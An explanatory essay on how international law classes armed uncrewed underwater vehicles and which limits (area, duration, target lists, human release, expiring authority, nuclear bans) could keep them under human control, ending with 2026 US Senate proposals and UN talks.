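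A large UUV can cross an ocean, carry weapons and return with nobody aboard. Sparrow and Lucas found an emerging consensus among lawyers that autonomous UUVs above a certain size are vessels, while a remotely piloted one could count as an extension of the ship that controls it. But a remotely piloted UUV may have no controlling ship, as when operators in Australia controlled the British vehicle *Excalibur* from land. A UUV might also begin a patrol under remote control and continue on its own after losing contact, and it would be odd if its legal status changed whenever the signal dropped. Tärnholm and Liwång wrote in 2022 that people were still discussing whether such systems were vessels, sensors or weapons.

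A navy could benefit from classing an uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV) as either a vessel or a weapon. Vessels have freedom of navigation on the high seas, provided they can avoid collisions. But traditionally only warships may carry out attacks at sea, so a UUV classed as a vessel might also need to qualify as a warship. Lawyers disagree about whether a UUV whose officer and crew are on land would meet the definition of a warship. Classing the UUV as a weapon avoids this problem, because the attack is then attributed to whoever launched it.

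Calling an armed UUV a weapon creates another problem, because it makes the vehicle look like a drifting mine. International law prohibits drifting mines that do not disarm themselves within an hour, because they threaten all shipping, even though the risk to any one ship is small. Governments did not object much to the CAPTOR mine, but it was anchored and ignored surface ships. Sparrow and Lucas warn that merchant crews might avoid waters where armed UUVs operate, even if the vehicles almost never made mistakes. They still expect governments to accept armed UUVs eventually, as happened with crewed submarines.

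A vehicle like *Excalibur*, which launches a torpedo and survives, is more convincingly called a vessel, because the torpedo is clearly the weapon and the UUV does what a submarine does. Russia's Poseidon is easier to call a weapon, since it destroys itself when it attacks. In either case, a navy should not be able to call its UUV a vessel while it crosses the ocean and then a weapon after an attack.

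### People in the water

Sparrow and Lucas explain that seafarers also have a duty to rescue anyone lost at sea, including enemies, if they can do so without seriously endangering themselves. At Moehle's trial, the prosecutors argued that a submarine commander had to save the crew of a ship he had sunk if circumstances allowed. Circumstances often don't allow this, because a submarine has little spare room and a captain who surfaces to pick up survivors may lose his own crew.

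A UUV has no crew to put at risk, so Sparrow and Lucas suggest that its duty to rescue people might be stricter than a captain's. They also suggest that it might have no such duty if its designers gave it no means of rescuing anyone. A navy could then avoid the obligation by leaving out rescue equipment.

The Second Geneva Convention of 1949 makes this harder. It requires the warring parties themselves to take all possible measures after an engagement to search for the shipwrecked. The navy would owe this duty whether its UUV was a vessel or a weapon. A vehicle with no room for survivors could still surface and transmit their position so that others could pick them up. This would reveal where the attack had happened, which Eck was trying to prevent, but the navy would be risking only a machine.

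## What limits should bind an uncrewed vehicle out of contact?

A navy that sends an armed UUV out of contact has to settle most of what it may do before it leaves. The ways navies have controlled captains, mines and missiles suggest several limits:

- a bounded area and period
- a list of permitted targets
- a person's approval before the vehicle goes silent
- authority that runs out
- holding fire when in doubt
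- no nuclear weapons

Nobody appears to have published all of these together as a code for UUVs, and most would cost a navy something in a war.

### A patch of sea, an end date and a list of targets

An area limit would let a vehicle attack only where its commander has reason to expect enemy vessels. Orders alone didn't stop Helmut Patzig from sinking the *Llandovery Castle* far outside the zone in which he was allowed to attack hospital ships. A UUV could keep its torpedoes locked whenever it was outside its area, but it would need to know its position. Satellite navigation doesn't work under water, so a submerged vehicle estimates its position from its own movements, and the error grows until it gets a fix. If the error grew by one nautical mile a day, a vehicle that never got a fix would need a margin of 30 nautical miles by the end of a 30-day patrol.

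A boundary also gives the enemy a safe area outside it. In 1982, HMS *Conqueror* had to follow the *General Belgrano* for more than a day without firing because the cruiser was outside the exclusion zone.

An end date would keep a vehicle that its owners have lost from attacking a ship months after a war. It helps much less if the war ends early in a patrol. If peace came on the second day of a 30-day patrol, the vehicle could still attack ships for another four weeks.

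A target list limited to warships and military submarines would protect passenger liners such as the *Athenia*. It could also greatly reduce a submarine's military value, since the American submarine campaign against Japan was largely directed at freighters. The list would not have saved the *Awa Maru*, because Commander Loughlin thought he was firing at a destroyer. The rule would therefore have to specify the evidence needed to identify a ship as well as the types of ship that may be attacked. A UUV that needed both a matching sound and a clear image would not have fired in that night's fog, even at a real destroyer.

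The International Committee of the Red Cross has urged governments since 2021 to limit the targets, area, duration and scale of autonomous attacks. Directive 3000.09 leaves the time and area to the commander and sets no maximum for either.

Governments have not agreed on any binding international limits. At a United Nations conference in November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). The delegates agreed only to keep talking. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the agreement, which leaves open whether any future rules will be binding.

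### Release by a person, and holding fire

A UUV could leave port with torpedoes but no permission to use them. Before it went silent, a person who knew whether there was a war would have to release it to attack. This rule would remove the need to guess at sea whether war had begun, as Captain Savitsky did aboard B-59, because without a release the UUV could not fire, no matter what its sensors detected. This is like positive control, except that one order covers a whole patrol instead of a single launch.

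The disadvantage would arise mainly at the start of a war. Vehicles already at sea would need to receive the release, so an enemy planning a surprise attack would have a strong reason to jam or destroy the transmitters first.

People disagree about whether one release is enough. Johnston and Richardson wanted a human to direct each shot. British policy might require less, since it allows people to control a weapon by setting its limits in advance. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, told NOTUS that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm". On that view, a release given days before the vehicle finds a target may not be enough, because no one has made a moral judgment about attacking that particular ship.

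A default of holding fire would cover situations the other limits don't. A vehicle that could not identify a contact, or had received contradictory orders, would not attack. Loughlin's standing orders to attack had the opposite effect. Because the vehicle has no crew, holding fire would mainly endanger the ships it was protecting. An enemy who knew about the default could exploit it by making its warships sound unfamiliar.

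### Authority that expires

A navy could reduce the danger of attacks after a ceasefire, such as U-2336's in May 1945, by making an uncrewed vehicle's authority depend on continued contact. A long-standing rule similarly requires drifting mines to disarm themselves within an hour, though that limit depends only on time.

Suppose an uncrewed vehicle listens for a broadcast every 12 hours and loses its authority to fire after missing two in a row. Headquarters then orders a ceasefire and repeats the order in every broadcast. In the worst case, the ceasefire begins just after the vehicle has received a broadcast, and the vehicle misses the next two. It disarms after the second miss, so it can attack for at most about 24 hours after the ceasefire begins.

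The disadvantage is that the vehicle may also disarm when there is no ceasefire. Let *aₙ* be the probability that it gets through *n* broadcasts without missing two in a row. To do so, it must either receive the last broadcast, or miss the last one after receiving the one before. This gives

*aₙ* = 0.9*aₙ₋₁* + 0.09*aₙ₋₂*, with *a₀* = *a₁* = 1.

After 60 broadcasts, the chance that the vehicle has stayed armed throughout is about 0.58, so it has about a 42% chance of disarming at some point from ordinary bad reception alone. A navy with 20 such vehicles on patrol should expect about eight of them to disarm.

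The navy could choose a different number of misses:

| Misses in a row before disarming | Longest time it can attack after a ceasefire | Chance of disarming for no reason in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 hours | 99.8% |
| 2 | 24 hours | 42% |
| 3 | 36 hours | 5% |
| 4 | 48 hours | 0.5% |

The number of missed contacts the navy allows poses the always/never dilemma. Each extra one makes the vehicle much more likely to work when needed, but gives it another 12 hours in which it could sink a ship after the war has ended.

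If the vehicle listened every six hours and disarmed after missing four broadcasts in a row, the limit would still be 24 hours, but the chance of disarming needlessly would fall to about 1%. But the vehicle would have to bring an antenna near the surface twice as often, and broadcasts closer together are more likely to fail for the same reason.

The navy could also let the next good broadcast restore the vehicle's authority. Under the original two-miss rule, the vehicle would then be disarmed only about 1% of the time, or roughly seven hours in a 30-day patrol. But an enemy who could forge or replay a broadcast might rearm a vehicle after a ceasefire, so the vehicle would need a reliable way to check each message.

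Missed broadcasts often share a cause, such as the bad atmospheric conditions around USS *Queenfish* or the damaged mast on *Conqueror*. A UUV with a broken antenna would miss every later broadcast and, without an expiry rule, could keep attacking until its patrol ended. Assuming that misses are independent therefore understates the value of expiry. Under that assumption, a UUV with no expiry rule would receive the ceasefire order within 24 hours 99% of the time, so the navy would be accepting a 42% chance of disarming to deal with a 1% risk.

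An enemy could also disarm every vehicle in a wide area by jamming reception there for a day. A navy that expected this might change how many missed messages it allows before a vehicle disarms. It might allow more during a major war, when a sudden ceasefire is unlikely, and fewer in a crisis or during peace talks.

### If the controlling ship is lost

Some uncrewed vehicles may take their orders from a ship instead of a headquarters on land. Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raised the problem of losing that ship in November 2026, a month after the US Navy first sent an uncrewed surface vessel to sea with a carrier strike group. The Navy has not disclosed what the vessel carries, but its acting secretary, Hung Cao, said, "Imagine having more guns out there." The head of the Navy, Admiral Daryl Caudle, has warned that Ukraine's success with uncrewed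 systems will be hard to repeat across 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific. At such distances, there may be no other operator close enough to take over quickly.

When a submarine captain dies, the second-in-command takes over and already knows the orders and what is happening. A UUV has nobody aboard to take over. If its authority ended when its controlling ship was lost, an enemy could disarm every vehicle that ship controlled by sinking the ship. If its authority passed to another commander, that person would need the vehicle's codes, its orders and recent information about the area.

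The vehicle could not easily tell whether the controlling ship had sunk or had stopped transmitting to avoid detection. If a second commander took over while the first was still alive, the vehicle might receive conflicting orders from two people who were both entitled to give them.

Designers of computer networks handle a similar problem with a "lease", which is permission to control something that expires after a fixed time unless the holder renews it. A ship could hold a 24-hour lease on its vehicles, and a successor named before departure could take over only after the lease expired. As long as their clocks agreed, the two would never be in command at once. After the lease expired, the vehicle would hold its fire until the successor made contact with it.

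In most cases, the vehicle's authority to attack should lapse until someone renews it. The navy need not lose the vehicle, which could still choose its own methods, leave the area and wait at an agreed place for new orders. Transferring authority automatically to a successor is easier to justify in a war already under way, when the successor has the same mission and rules of engagement. Even then, silence alone should not be enough, as under President Eisenhower's instructions, and the successor should have evidence that the ship is lost.

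### Keeping people in control of nuclear weapons

Several governments have already promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment" (quoted in ExecutiveGov, 2023). Britain and France joined the United States in a similar statement that year. Britain also promised, in its 2022 policy on military AI, to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

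These are political promises, and later leaders could abandon them. Members of Congress have tried to put the American one into law. A 2023 bill would have banned federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon from an autonomous system without "meaningful human control". The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (March 2026) proposed banning the use of AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons. Gillibrand introduced a bill that June that would also have banned AI from nuclear targeting, but the Senate Armed Services Committee left that ban out of its defence bill, according to Arms Control Today.

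In late 2025, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command and control. The United States and Russia voted against it. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports broad support for a separate resolution on autonomous weapons in general. Neither resolution is legally binding.

Whether the promises cover a nuclear-armed UUV already at sea depends on its orders. If it waits for a coded message from a president or prime minister, a person still makes the decision. The vehicle would be like an SSBN under positive control, but with no crew who could refuse an unlawful order.

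A weapon like Russia's Poseidon is a harder case, because the president might change his mind during the days it took to reach its target. The American promise covers decisions to "terminate" nuclear use. This probably refers to ending a nuclear war, since nobody can recall American ballistic missiles after launch, but it could mean that somebody must be able to call back a weapon like Poseidon.

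The greatest danger would come from a UUV with orders to attack if it received no messages for a set time. Software would have to determine whether the country had been destroyed, as a British captain might before opening a letter of last resort. A government could argue that humans had kept control because a person chose the condition in advance, and the American and Chinese presidents' statement does not clearly rule out that argument. The US promise is stronger here because it requires human involvement in actions that inform the president's decision and in those that carry it out.

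Russia and North Korea, which both say they have tested nuclear-capable UUVs, took no part in these joint statements.

A ban on nuclear weapons aboard UUVs would be simpler than deciding how much human control is enough. It would also rule out an uncrewed version of what happened on B-59. Britain and the United States would lose little, because their SSBNs can already retaliate after an attack. Russia would have to give up a weapon it designed partly to get around missile defences, so it would probably refuse.

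### The Senate's fail-safe rules

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved the most detailed recent American proposal for limiting autonomous weapons, as part of the annual defence bill. According to Arms Control Today, operators would have to be able to supervise the weapons, stop their attacks and take manual control through a fail-safe. The weapons would have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The bill would also ban using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But the committee broadly supported autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

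A submerged UUV could not meet all these requirements literally. Supervision and manual control need a two-way link, which is usually unavailable under water. An order to stop is much easier to send. A 512-bit digital signature, enough to prove the order is genuine, would take about ten seconds to send over a 50-bit-per-second VLF channel.

An earlier bill by Senator Mark Kelly, parts of which the committee adopted, allows for this difficulty. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026) would require a weapon to have a fail-safe for manual control when an enemy jams or deceives it, but only "when appropriate given system design". The Pentagon could argue that a link to the operator is not appropriate for a vehicle designed to work without one. The bill sets no limits on area, period or type of target, and does not require authority to expire. It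 does require independent testers to try to defeat a weapon while its communications are disrupted, which would be a useful test for a UUV.

Other senators' bills classify weapons differently. One published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026) sorts them into two levels by the danger to people if the weapon fails, and an armed UUV would almost certainly belong in the higher one. The *HALO Act Text* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select "or" engage targets without further intervention by, or communication with, an operator. Because of the "or", this definition could cover a UUV sent after a single ship chosen by a human, which Directive 3000.09 would normally treat as semi-autonomous.

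ARI, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed the committee's text in *Senate NDAA draft strengthens human oversight of autonomous weapons*. It said the House's draft had failed to strengthen human control. Experts who spoke to Small Wars Journal were more cautious about the Senate's rules. One, Tsotniashvili, called them a step forward but warned that, without ways to hold people accountable, they might preserve only the appearance of human control. The ethicist Jovana Davidovic said that developers' decisions matter more as weapons become more autonomous. They matter especially for a UUV out of contact, because its operator cannot correct them during an attack.

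The rules would also depend on the Pentagon's testing office, which would have to check that weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt. Arms Control Today reported that the Pentagon's budget request for the year proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds.

The bill stalled in the full Senate on 14 July, when a vote to move towards debating it passed 50 to 46 but fell short of the 60 votes needed, and its supporters were still trying to bring it up at the end of the month, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House passed its own version 216 to 212 in July. As approved in committee, that version required the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but left most of the details to the department. The compromise between the two versions was still not public in early December, according to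 The Jerusalem Post's *US-Israel defense, intelligence proposals likely to be dropped from NDAA*, so it was unclear whether the fail-safe rules or the nuclear ban would become law.
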